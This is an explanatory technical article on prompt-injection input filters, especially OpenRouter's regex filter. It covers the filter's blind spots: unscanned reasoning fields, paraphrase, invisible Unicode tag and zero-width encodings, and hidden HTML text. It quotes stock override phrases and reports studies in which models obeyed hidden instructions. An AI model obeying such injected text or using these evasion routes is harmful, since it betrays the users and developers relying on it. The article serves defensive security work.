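# Input filters for reasoning tags, hidden instructions and tool commands in language-model prompts

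## How a prompt reaches the model and where an input filter sits

An input filter is a program or model that inspects text before a large language model reads it, then passes, flags, changes or blocks the text. Companies put these filters in front of chatbots and agents (language models that can also run tools, for instance to search the web or send mail). Their main purpose is to guard against prompt injection, in which the model treats text from a less trusted source as an instruction. Some filters look for suspicious wording. Others check the format of the input for tags that mark a passage as the model's own reasoning, strings that imitate the start of a system message or a tool call, or characters that people can't see. The effectiveness of any filter depends on how a message is processed between being typed and reaching the model.

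### From messages to one sequence

OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format uses the example of a user asking an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. Harmony is the input format of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. The application sends the question as part of a list of messages, each with a role that labels the kind of source its text comes from. gpt-oss uses five roles: system, for the date and the reasoning effort; developer, for the application's own instructions and its list of tools; user; assistant, for the model's output; and tool, for whatever a tool returns. In the example, the developer message specifies a friendly tone and defines three functions, one of which fetches the current weather for a named place.

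A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, the numbered units into which software cuts text, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. It cannot take in a list of messages, so a chat template, a fixed format that ships with the model, joins them into one text with markers between them. A marker is a visible string that opens or closes a role, a reasoning block or a tool call. Markers differ even between closely related models. Of two models built on Mistral-7B, one wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers and the other puts a role marker before every message. Either model would perform much worse with the wrong markers. Many templates end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

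Next, the tokenizer turns the text into numbers. An ordinary word becomes one or a few numbers, while a marker becomes a single reserved number that the model has learned in training to read as a real boundary. The vocabulary entry that links the marker's string to its number is called a control token. In gpt-oss, 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the message's header from its content, and 200007 closes it. The model receives the system message, the developer's instructions, the question about San Francisco and the opening of the reply as one continuous row of numbers, and it has no other information about who wrote each part.

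### When a user types a marker

Users can type markers too. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and demonstrates it with the tokenizer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The tokenizer converts the plain-text marker for the start of the assistant's turn into one number, 32001, the same reserved identifier the server uses to open a genuine turn. When the `split_special_tokens` option is on, the tokenizer converts the same characters into six ordinary numbers, which don't mark a turn boundary.

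The cause is that one function encodes both the template, which must be able to produce reserved identifiers, and the message text, which must not (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026, *Nameless Tokenization*). The sample code for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, uses the template to build a single string and then tokenizes it whole, with no record of which characters came from the user. Willison expected the standard template function to keep template and message text separate, but asked for confirmation. An audit of 256 deployed tokenizers by Yang and colleagues has since contradicted that expectation.

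In their definition of safety, C is the set of reserved identifiers that the template uses, and E(t) is the set of numbers that the tokenizer makes from a text t. The channel is unforgeable when E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t an attacker could choose, that is, when no typed text produces a reserved identifier. An ordinary tokenizer fails this condition in the simplest case, when t is the marker itself.

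A reserved identifier affects the model regardless of who or what produced it, and sometimes the model itself produces one by accident. In a post about GPT-4's end-of-document marker, Carlini (2023) describes a chat about an older tokenizer in which the model emitted that marker and then started writing about obesity. Carlini guesses that the chat software stopped only at a different marker, the one for the end of a conversation, while the model still treated the end-of-document marker as the end of one document and the start of another.

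### Reasoning blocks and tool calls

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, in a block set off by special markers. In gpt-oss, this work goes into an "analysis" channel, which OpenAI advises developers not to show to users because it was not trained to the same safety standards as the final answer. Other software also depends on the markers. Qwen's sample code finds the last occurrence of token ID 151668, which closes the reasoning block, and treats everything up to that point as reasoning and the rest as the reply.

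In the weather example, the model first writes a short reasoning note that it needs the weather function. It then writes a tool call, which is a message addressed to that function with the location as structured data, ending in identifier 200012. When the model produces this identifier, the serving software stops it, runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a tool message, and restarts the model on the whole sequence. The software should usually drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but during a tool call it keeps the reasoning because the model needs it to continue.

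*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes roles as levels of privilege. The user tag marks text as external and possibly hostile. The tool-result tag marks text as outside material that the model can use but should never obey. The reasoning tag marks text as the model's own conclusions, which it should trust and act on. A user's sentence that passes for reasoning therefore escapes the scrutiny a request would get, because the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached.

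This also explains why an attacker might forge assistant text even though OpenAI's guide ranks it below the user's. The guide's order of priority in a conflict is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. This ranking applies to instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out the same principle, that every instruction has a level of authority and the model should favour the higher one. Forged reasoning does not have to outrank the user's instructions, because it enters the prompt as a conclusion, not an instruction.

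An application's software executes the tool calls it finds in the model's output, so a call typed into a prompt should not run by itself. However, the model may repeat the call or mistake it for the record of one it made earlier. A forged tool result can present a false fact as coming from a service that the application relies on. Ye and colleagues found that models also infer a text's role from how it sounds, not only from its markers.

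### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted for translation could make GPT-3 print a taunt instead of translating it. According to the security firm NCC Group, Jon Cefalu had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, and the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

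The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which a database treats text that a visitor typed into a form as a command and runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database never interprets it as one. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

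That pessimism seems right for persuasion in plain words. Forged markers are different because the tokenizer determines whether typed text can produce a reserved identifier, and an engineer can change the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues call this the only part of the problem where a guarantee is possible.

### Where a filter can act, and how

The raw text, as the user or web page supplied it, is the easiest thing to inspect. An application developer needs only the string, and searching it for known markers or phrases takes almost no time. But a search can miss a phrase that is spelled differently, so many filters normalize the text first. They convert letter case and variant characters to a standard form, remove invisible characters, and may also decode encoded passages. The software company Red Hat lists cleaning and normalizing among its defences for retrieved documents. The order of steps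 matters because if the application forwards a different version of the text from the one the filter inspected, the model reads text that the filter hasn't checked.

A filter that runs at tokenization can check whether a string produces a reserved identifier, which is more precise than judging whether the string resembles a marker. But only whoever runs the model can filter at this stage. According to OpenAI's guide, developers who use gpt-oss through a provider's interface leave the formatting to the provider, so they cannot intervene there.

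Tool results arrive after the rest of the prompt. A filter that checks only the question about San Francisco would miss an indirect injection in the weather service's reply, because the filter runs before the reply arrives. If an agent reads twenty web pages for one task, the filter has to check twenty more texts, and each one could cause a false alarm.

When a filter finds suspicious text, it can flag the text for a log or a human reviewer and let it through, redact the suspicious part, block the whole request, or rewrite the text. A filter that changes text instead of rejecting it is a sanitizer. Yang and colleagues compare three ways of sanitizing a marker: stripping deletes it, masking replaces it with a placeholder, and escaping swaps its characters for look-alikes that the tokenizer does not recognize as a marker. Most messages contain no markers, so sanitizing does not change them.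 But if a programmer includes markers on purpose to ask why a chat template is failing, the model's answer will be based on the altered text.

Separate controls cover what the model does after it receives the prompt. An output check reads the model's answer before the user sees it and looks for problems such as passwords, personal data or a broken format. Permissions apply where the tool runs. Red Hat describes a tool that accepts only certain parameters, has only the access it needs, and verifies authorization itself rather than relying on the model. A mail tool without permission to send to outside addresses will block such a request whatever led the model to make it, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the attack.

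David C advises designers to rely more on such fixed limits than on keeping malicious text away from the model, and is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording them. The post also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule is good but hard to follow in some tasks. An assistant that answers mail from strangers has to read their text and send mail in the same task, so a filter may still be worth having for the remaining risk. Red Hat recommends using all the layers together so that one can catch what another missed.

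### Three rates and the attacker who adapts

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 carry an attack, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will catch 9 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so about 11 in 12 of its alarms will be false.

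The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. It describes the whole system rather than the filter alone, because the model may ignore an attack that the filter misses or follow one that the filter flags but does not block.

All three depend on which attacks and which harmless texts the testers chose. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) observes that attackers who adapt can push the detection rate close to zero, and that harmless prompts that look malicious raise the false positive rate. The attacks in a fixed test set were written before the defence under test or without regard to it, but real attackers can look at the defence first. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests both kinds of attacker. The non-adaptive one does not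 know the defence and uses one fixed attack, while the adaptive one may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack after each response.

Defences can do far worse against adaptive attacks than on standard benchmarks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports defences that held attack success to as little as 1% on a standard benchmark but let through more than 95% of adaptive attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes a similar test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks against this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. These percentages are a poor guide to the model's successors, but attackers can still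 tailor attacks to a particular model. NIST has since helped to analyse a public competition in which people attacked 13 frontier models, on the view that human attackers give a better test of how a defence will hold up.

Repeated attempts widen the gap further. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 25 attempts give it a 22% chance of working at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent. When NIST's testers ran five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of working, the rate would have risen to almost 100%.

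## OpenRouter's pattern filter for prompt injection

OpenRouter gives developers one interface to models from many companies and forwards each request to a provider that runs the chosen model. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenRouter added an optional input filter in April 2026 that searches requests for known prompt injections before forwarding them. The filter is free and adds very little delay. It uses a list of text patterns and some steps for decoding disguised injections, with no trained model. OpenRouter documents the filter in enough detail that a reader can work out by hand what it will do with most messages.

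### How one pattern covers 640 phrases

The patterns are regular expressions, a compact notation for describing sets of strings. The simplest ones match a single phrase. For example, Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) starts with a filter whose only pattern is "ignore all previous instructions". It matches that phrase in any capitalization, but does not match "ignore previous instructions".

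OpenRouter took its list partly from OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security. OWASP's version of the pattern makes "all" and the final "s" optional, which gives four phrases. OpenRouter's version also accepts "prior" for "previous", then an optional adjective from a list of 15 (such as "safety" or "original"), then any of five nouns, singular or plural. That makes

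2 ("all" or not) × 2 ("previous" or "prior") × 16 (an adjective or none) × 10 (the nouns) = 640

phrases, with any amount of white space between the words.

OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* listed 33 patterns in July 2026, compared with four in OWASP's sample code. Twenty-six of OpenRouter's patterns match wording, such as a claim that earlier instructions are void, an order to enter developer mode, or a request to reveal the system prompt. The other seven match text that imitates a prompt's format.

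A regular expression matches characters regardless of what the sentence means. OpenRouter's 640-phrase pattern also matches "do not ignore previous instructions", because it doesn't check the preceding words. Other patterns match ordinary office text. A policy notice that "supersedes all previous guidelines" matches, and so does a server manual that explains how to "enter maintenance mode". An email with "[Internal]" in its subject line matches a pattern for fake role labels. So does a bug report with a line that begins "System: Windows 11".

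Trained detectors can also raise false alarms over common words. In *Model updates* (March 2026), the security company CrowdStrike announced that its detector now raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore".

### Flag, redact or block

A customer chooses one of three actions for a match. In flag mode, OpenRouter records the match and forwards the request unchanged. In redact mode, it replaces the matching words with the placeholder `[PROMPT_INJECTION]` and forwards the rest. In block mode, it rejects the whole request with an HTTP 403 error and forwards nothing.

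Redaction can leave part of an attack in place. OWASP's first example of a direct injection combines the stock override phrase with a demand that the model reveal its system prompt. None of OpenRouter's patterns matches the demand as OWASP words it, so redaction removes the override phrase and forwards the demand, which the model may still refuse. PromptGate's *Prompt Injection* describes a similar pattern filter that can only block, because its developers see no useful way to mask an injection attempt. Redaction makes more sense for a long document with one bad sentence, since the user can still get a summary of the rest.

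Several guardrails, OpenRouter's term for bundles of settings, can apply to the same request, for example one set on the workspace and another on the API key. OpenRouter then applies the most restrictive action, with block taking precedence over redact and redact over flag. If the workspace default is to block, a team that sets its own key to flag mode for a trial will still see blocked requests.

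The 403 error can be confusing too, because OpenRouter also returns it when a customer exceeds a budget or requests a model that the guardrail does not allow. Developers can make OpenRouter list every guardrail stage that ran by adding a header to their requests.

### Undoing disguises

Exact patterns are easy to defeat with a typing error, and language models usually understand misspelled words. OpenRouter therefore runs several further checks.

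One check looks for words whose middle letters are out of order, such as "ignroe" for "ignore". In July the target words were "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "delete", "system", "prompt" and "instructions". OWASP's sample code for this kind of check compares a word with each target and reports a match if the two have the same length, the same first and last letters, and the same middle letters in any order.

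A correctly spelled word also meets those conditions, so OWASP's code, as written, would refuse any message containing "system" or "delete", including a question about how to delete a file. It would also miss "delte", which OWASP gives as an example of a scrambled word, because it is one letter shorter than "delete". OpenRouter says its check looks for variants of the target words, so presumably it lets correct spellings through.

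A second check detects misspellings inside a phrase. The filter looks for groups of words structured like one of its patterns and allows each eligible keyword one error: an added, missing or wrong letter, or two neighbouring letters swapped. It also allows keywords whose middle letters are scrambled. It reports a match only if at least one keyword is misspelled and the corrected phrase matches one of the exact patterns. The check catches "Ignore previous saefty rules" because the corrected phrase is among the 640, but misses "Delte previous instructions" because no exact pattern covers "delete previous instructions".

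This rule keeps the check for misspelled phrases from turning an allowed sentence into a forbidden one. The check for scrambled single words runs separately and has no such rule. According to OpenRouter's description, typing "sytsem" in a harmless question could therefore trigger the filter, even though the correct spelling would not.

The filter also decodes passages in Base64 and hexadecimal, two ways of writing data with a small set of characters. A model may understand an encoded instruction that a search of the original text would miss. After decoding, the filter looks for six keywords: "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "system" and "prompt". One keyword appears to be enough, which makes this check stricter than the search of plain text. An encoded configuration file that mentions a "system" would match, but in plain text the same file would match only if it contained a longer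 phrase from the pattern list.

To catch words with a space between every letter, the filter removes those spaces and runs all the patterns again. Most of the patterns require white space between words, so the filter can't delete every space. In OpenRouter's example, the gaps between words are wider than those between letters, which may be how the filter finds the word boundaries. Another stage handles invisible and look-alike characters.

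### No pattern for reasoning tags

Five of the seven format patterns detect fake role labels. They match the words "system", "assistant", "developer", "tool" or "function" in angle brackets, certain role names in square brackets, and lines that begin with "System:". The other two match control tokens from the ChatML and Llama 3 formats and from DeepSeek's models.

None of the 33 patterns includes reasoning-block tags or tool-call markers. The pattern for "tool" and "function" matches only when the closing bracket comes right after the word, so it misses longer tag names that begin with "tool". The control-token patterns also omit the Phi-3-mini marker from Willison's demonstration and the gpt-oss markers, including the one that introduces the model's analysis channel.

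How much these omissions matter depends on whether the provider's tokenizer turns typed markers into ordinary text. If it does, a forged marker loses its special number before it reaches the model. If not, OpenRouter's filter could be a useful second check, but only for markers on its list.

OWASP's cheat sheet lists "Thought/Observation Injection", the forging of reasoning steps and tool outputs, among the attacks on agents, but none of the four patterns in its sample code covers it. One of OWASP's test lines for filters starts with the label "Thought:", followed by a resolution to ignore safety guidelines. Both filters catch that line, but because of the words about ignoring safety guidelines, not the label. A forged thought that contained only a false conclusion would match no pattern in either filter.

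Customers can fill part of this gap by writing their own regular expressions, which could match the reasoning tags of a particular model. These custom patterns can redact or block but have no flag mode, so a customer can't test one on live traffic without enforcing it. They also apply only to user messages, so they would miss the same tags in a tool result. OpenRouter rejects some expressions, including those with one repetition inside another, because a computer can take an enormous amount of time trying every way to match them against certain texts.

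### Which parts of a request the filter scans

In June 2026, OpenRouter's *Prompt Injection Detection* described the filter's scope as "all user-supplied message content". OpenRouter's documentation from late 2026 is much more specific.

| Part of the request | Scanned by default? |
|---|---|
| Text in system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages | Yes |
| Tool-call arguments in the form of a string | Yes |
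| Tool-call arguments in the form of a JSON object | No |
| Files, images, audio and refusals | No |
| The message fields `reasoning` and `reasoning_details` | No |
| The `prediction` field, for text that the caller expects in the answer | No |
| Content blocks in a provider's own format, such as Anthropic's blocks for search results, documents and tool results | No |

OpenRouter adds that this list of exceptions is incomplete and that any field it forwards without inspecting reaches the model unscreened.

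Some of these exceptions depend only on how the data is formatted. When the assistant in the weather example requests the forecast for San Francisco, the filter scans the location if it is sent in a string that encodes the structured data, but not if it is sent in a JSON object. Similarly, the filter scans the weather service's reply if the application returns it as text in a tool message. It doesn't scan replies in Anthropic's own tool-result block, which OpenRouter forwards unchanged, so an injection there reaches the model. Web pages and retrieved documents can also arrive in these blocks. A developer who relies on the filter has to know which format the application uses.

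The action also affects what the filter can find. A message may contain several pieces of text. In flag and block modes the filter joins them before searching, but in redact mode it searches each piece separately because it has to replace words in their original place. The filter can therefore flag or block a phrase split across two pieces, but not redact it.

The default scope can also block legitimate requests. The filter scans system messages, so if a system prompt warns the model about people who will tell it to "ignore previous instructions", block mode rejects every request the application sends. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so one match in an earlier turn can block every later turn until the application removes the matching text.

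A customer can avoid the first problem by setting `scan_scope` to `user_only`, which limits the filter to user messages. The filter then also stops scanning tool results, where the user is often the victim of an injection. If several guardrails apply to a request, the filter scans all messages if any of them is set to do so.

### The gap in the reasoning fields

OpenRouter returns a model's reasoning in a separate field of the reply, and the application may need to send it back on the next turn. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* tells developers who want to preserve reasoning between turns to send back the earlier output in its original order. An application that uses Anthropic's models with both reasoning and tools must include the earlier reasoning blocks when it sends a tool's result, according to *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* from LiteLLM, another interface to many models.

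OpenRouter forwards this text to the provider as reasoning without scanning it, which is a serious gap in a filter meant to protect a model's reasoning. An attacker who can write to the field doesn't need to forge a tag, because the router will present the text as the model's earlier thinking. Ye and colleagues describe reasoning as the role whose contents a model should trust and act on, which makes the field a valuable target.

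A user typing into a chat window normally cannot write to this field. The risk is greater if an application keeps the conversation in the user's browser and accepts whatever the browser sends back, because the user can then edit the reasoning. A provider could stop this by checking whether its own model produced the reasoning, but OpenRouter's filter does not check this.

Text can also enter the field without any tampering. A model that reads a hostile web page may copy some of it into its reasoning, which the application then returns on the next turn. The filter may have scanned the page when it arrived, but it will not scan the copy. By default, the filter does scan reasoning that the application puts in a user message, as in an example from OpenRouter's guide to reasoning that passes one model's reasoning to another.

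Running the existing patterns on the reasoning fields would not solve the problem. A model that notices an attack may write in its reasoning that the user wants it to ignore previous instructions and that it should refuse. The filter would match that sentence and, in block mode, reject the request even though the model was behaving well. Redaction would change reasoning that some providers require the application to return. A forged conclusion could also pass the scan, because it doesn't need an override phrase. An application would do better to store the reasoning on its own server and refuse any version the user sends, since that protects the text whatever it contains.

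### Three messages through the filter

The filter easily catches stock phrases. When a user message contains "Ignore all previous instructions", the 640-phrase pattern matches it, even with random capitals or extra spaces. Block mode then rejects the request, while redact mode removes the phrase. Later checks catch many misspellings. The filter is useful against people who copy well-known attacks from the internet, and it requires almost no computation per request.

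The second message is a harmless security manual, such as OWASP's cheat sheet, which a developer might paste into a chat to ask for a summary. The sheet quotes the stock phrase several times, and the filter can't tell a quotation from a command. The sheet also matches at least six other patterns, including those for developer mode and for revealing the system prompt. It contains scrambled keywords too, and the stock phrase in both Base64 and hexadecimal. In block mode, the developer gets an error instead of a summary.

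OpenRouter offers an allowlist of up to 200 active phrases for such cases. Before the patterns run, the filter temporarily replaces each listed phrase with neutral text so that it cannot match. OpenRouter suggests this for a security-training chatbot, or for a support assistant whose standard replies contain "ignore previous instructions". But the exemption applies to the whole account rather than to a single document or application, so a customer who allowlists that phrase because of the manual also allows it in a real attack.

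Even that would not get the cheat sheet through, because the allowlist does not affect the checks for scrambled words and encoded text. If either check finds something, OpenRouter flags or redacts the full message regardless of any exemptions. The developer could switch to flag mode or attach the sheet as a file, which the filter does not scan. A customer can also mark the match as a false positive in OpenRouter's logs, which helps OpenRouter improve the filter but does not release the blocked request.

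The third message makes the same request as the first, asking the model to set aside the developer's instructions, but in everyday language that matches none of the patterns. It has no misspelled or scrambled keywords, encoded passages or spaces between letters, so the later checks have nothing to undo. OpenRouter forwards the message unchanged in all three modes and doesn't log it.

A longer list would catch more paraphrases but also match more harmless text, and no list could cover every way to phrase a request. All 33 patterns are in English. OWASP acknowledges that attackers can defeat content filters by trying enough variations. It cites research by Hughes and colleagues in which an automated attack kept changing the capitals, spacing and word order of a harmful request until one version worked. With enough attempts, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 89% of the time and against Claude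 3.5 Sonnet 78% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and the research tested attempts to make models break their safety rules, so the figures don't measure OpenRouter's filter. The filter's normalization would undo some of these changes, but it has no step that handles rewording.

### "A filter, not a security boundary"

OpenRouter calls pattern screening "a filter, not a security boundary" and does not claim that it stops determined attackers. The result for the third message supports this description. OpenRouter says that screening reduces how often known injections reach a model but does not make it safe to give that model broad permissions. It advises customers to put authorization checks and human approval at the point where tools run, to give the model only the data and actions that a request needs, and not to rely on screening to protect secrets in a system prompt.

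OpenRouter's documentation also recommends starting in flag mode with representative traffic and switching to redaction or blocking only when the false positive rate is acceptable. This is sensible, especially as the documentation gives no detection or false positive rate for the filter. A general figure would be of limited use, because a company that handles server manuals may see many more false alarms than one that answers questions about recipes.

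During the trial, attacks that match a pattern still reach the model because the filter is in flag mode. Somebody also has to read the flagged messages to find out how many were harmless. The log contains only matches, so it cannot show how many attacks the filter missed. To estimate that, a customer would need to send the filter a separate set of attacks, including some written by people who have read the pattern list.

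## Instructions hidden in invisible characters, page markup and encodings

An attacker can hide an instruction for a language model in a document because the model receives the underlying characters, while a person sees only what the screen displays. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Web pages and PDFs can also contain ordinary words styled so that nobody sees them.

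### Characters with no visible shape

Unicode's tag characters are invisible copies of the basic letters, digits and punctuation marks. Each one's number is the ordinary character's number plus hexadecimal E0000, so capital R, which is 52 in hexadecimal, has an invisible copy at E0052. Unicode created them to label the language of a passage but later abandoned that use. They remain in the standard, and models' tokenizers still treat them as distinct tokens, according to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026). A sentence written in tag characters takes up no space on the screen, but a model may be able to read it letter by letter.

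Zero-width characters are also invisible, but they have everyday uses, such as marking where a long word may break at the end of a line. Inserting one in the middle of "ignore" doesn't change how the word looks to a person, but it stops a pattern filter from finding the six letters in a row. Two different zero-width characters can also serve as the 0 and 1 of a binary code. In Graves's tests, a 12-character instruction encoded this way, at eight binary digits per character, became 96 invisible characters, compared with only 12 when tag characters are used.

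A related trick is to replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. The Cyrillic "і" looks exactly like the Latin "i" but has a different Unicode number, so a search for a word spelled with the Latin letter misses the same word spelled with the Cyrillic one.

### Searching a cleaned copy

To catch these disguises, OpenRouter makes cleaned copies of each message and runs its patterns on both the copies and the original. The filter first decodes tag characters into the letters they stand for. It then removes other invisible characters and combining marks, which are accents that Unicode stores separately from their letters. Next, it applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that turns typographic variants, such as extra-wide letters, into plain ones. The filter also removes the brackets from bracketed letters, drops accents from Latin letters, and uses a short table to replace look-alike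 letters with Latin ones. If someone writes "ignore" with a Cyrillic "і" and a zero-width space in the middle, the cleaned copy contains the plain word, and the pattern that covers 640 phrases can match it.

If an attacker has used invisible characters instead of spaces, deleting them runs the words together, and most of the patterns no longer match. OpenRouter therefore also searches a second copy of the text in which each invisible character is treated as a gap. It also rejoins fragments that together spell a keyword from the patterns.

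OpenRouter uses these copies only for the search and forwards the original text, so accented names and unusual scripts reach the model intact. In flag mode, the invisible instruction reaches the model too. In redact mode, the filter can't map a match in the cleaned copy back to the exact original characters, so it replaces the whole piece of text, which could be an entire web page. If the match is in the arguments of a tool call, the filter replaces every string value in them, including the harmless ones. It doesn't change field names, so a disguised phrase in a field name would survive.

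The filter also reports tag characters when no pattern matches, unless they belong to a flag emoji. This seems sensible, since people rarely have an innocent reason to use them. OpenRouter doesn't describe a similar rule for zero-width characters, or a step that decodes them as binary. As described, the filter would delete a binary message written in zero-width characters from the copy it searches, but leave it in the text that the model receives.

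### Flags, accents and joiners

The exception exists for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Each consists of a black flag emoji, tag characters that spell a region code, and a final tag character that ends the sequence. OpenRouter accepts sequences of this form with up to eight letters or digits. To catch words hidden in invented flags, the filter removes only the three real flags from its cleaned copy and decodes the letters in any others. It also searches a copy with all flags removed, in case a flag separates two words of a forbidden phrase. National flags such as the British one use different characters and need no exception.

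OpenRouter's filter converts some Russian and Greek letters to Latin look-alikes for the search, but it reports a match only if the result fits one of its English patterns, which ordinary Russian does not. Accented Latin text is slightly more likely to cause a false match. For example, a line that starts with "Systém:", the Czech word for "system", matches the pattern for fake role labels just as "System:" does. The filter can also miss disguised text, because its look-alike table covers only letters that are visually identical to Latin ones.

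A sanitizer that deletes invisible characters from the forwarded text has to be more careful, because its mistakes reach the model. Graves recommends removing tag characters but warns against removing every zero-width character. In Indic scripts, such as the one used for Hindi, zero-width joiners affect how neighbouring letters combine, so deleting them can change how a word is written. Many emoji also depend on joiners. Without them, a family emoji can turn into a row of separate people. Graves suggests looking instead for the sequences that encode messages. This should be feasible for binary code, because a joiner in a Hindi word normally sits between two visible letters, while a hidden message needs dozens of zero-width characters in a row.

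### Do models obey what people can't see?

Graves tested this with 30 trivia questions. Each had a visible correct answer, and an invisible instruction asked the model to give a different one. Graves encoded the instructions both in tag characters and in zero-width binary code, with four levels of help:

- no hint that anything was hidden;
- a note in the system prompt saying that certain invisible characters contained an instruction;
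- full rules for decoding them;
- full rules, with the hidden instruction reworded to override earlier instructions.

Two encodings at four levels made eight versions of each question. A ninth version with nothing hidden served as a control, so the 30 questions produced 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and repeated most of them at least three times, producing 8,308 outputs. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

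| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

A later ranking in the paper lists the models in the same order but with much lower percentages, such as 47.4% for Sonnet. The ranking is labelled as covering models with tools, but its figures appear to average the runs with and without tools.

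The tool matters because a model can use it to write a short program that translates the hidden characters, which reduces the difficult part to simple arithmetic. But the averages in the table include the runs with hints, which were three quarters of the total. Without hints, the models complied in at most 1.1% of cases when they had no tools and in 0 to 11% of cases with tools.

The unhinted figures are the relevant ones for most indirect injections, because someone who controls only a web page cannot add decoding rules to the application's system prompt. The higher rates depend on telling the model how to decode the text, which Graves points out is more plausible when an attacker also controls the description of a tool or plugin that the model reads. Even an unprompted decoding rate of 11% would be worrying for an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day and can spend money.

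The models also differed in which encodings they could read. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of the instructions in binary code but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters and 48–68% of those in binary code. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers explain the difference, but didn't test this. A filter that caught only tag characters would have blocked few of the instructions that GPT-5.2 followed.

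Graves also reports that the override wording made Sonnet more compliant and Opus and GPT-5.2 less compliant. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the override wording always came with full decoding rules, while the figures for the plain wording include runs with weaker hints or none. Sonnet's rise from 43.7% to 59.6% could come from the better hints. Opus's fall from 32.0% to 23.9% is more convincing because it happened despite the better hints. The percentages may not hold for the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since these tests.

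### Text hidden by page styling

Text can be hidden in a web page without unusual characters. A page arrives as HTML, a file of words and markup, along with rules for its appearance that the browser applies when it draws the page. These rules can shrink a paragraph to a single pixel, give it the colour of the background, or keep it from appearing at all.

Many applications don't render the page. They use a text extractor, which quickly removes the markup and returns the words the model needs. If the extractor ignores the styling that hides a sentence, that sentence appears in the output indistinguishable from the visible text around it. An application that gives the model the raw HTML also passes on comments, which browsers don't display.

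A pattern filter can match hidden text of this kind more easily than invisible characters, because the text consists of normal letters. But the best evidence that the text is suspicious is its formatting, which is lost before the filter runs. The extracted phrase "Recommend this product" looks the same whether it came from an ordinary advertisement or from white letters hidden on a white background.

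Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test of this weakness at the security company Forcepoint. Researchers there hid an instruction in an email's HTML and ran the email through a summarizer with no guardrails. They set their success criteria in advance and ran harmless emails for comparison. As the title indicates, the hidden text changed the summary every time. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, study the same kind of attack on tools that summarize web pages.

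An extractor could avoid the problem by leaving out everything a browser would hide, but some hidden text is useful. Web designers add invisible labels for blind people who use screen readers, and menus often stay hidden until someone clicks. An assistant that fills in forms may need both. A safer extractor could keep such text and mark it as hidden for the filter.

### What researchers have found on the web

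In 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first searched for common injection phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each one belonged in its page, and checked the results by hand. They needed the later steps because most of the initial matches were harmless. Research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases that attackers use. OWASP's cheat sheet triggers OpenRouter's filter for the same reason.

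Many of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI agents stay away. Others were instructions for an assistant to add useful context to its summary. A smaller number were attempts to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

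Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. The count also includes visible text, and the archive leaves out most social media. The rise is reasonable evidence that people are putting malicious instructions in web pages more often, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to encounter one.

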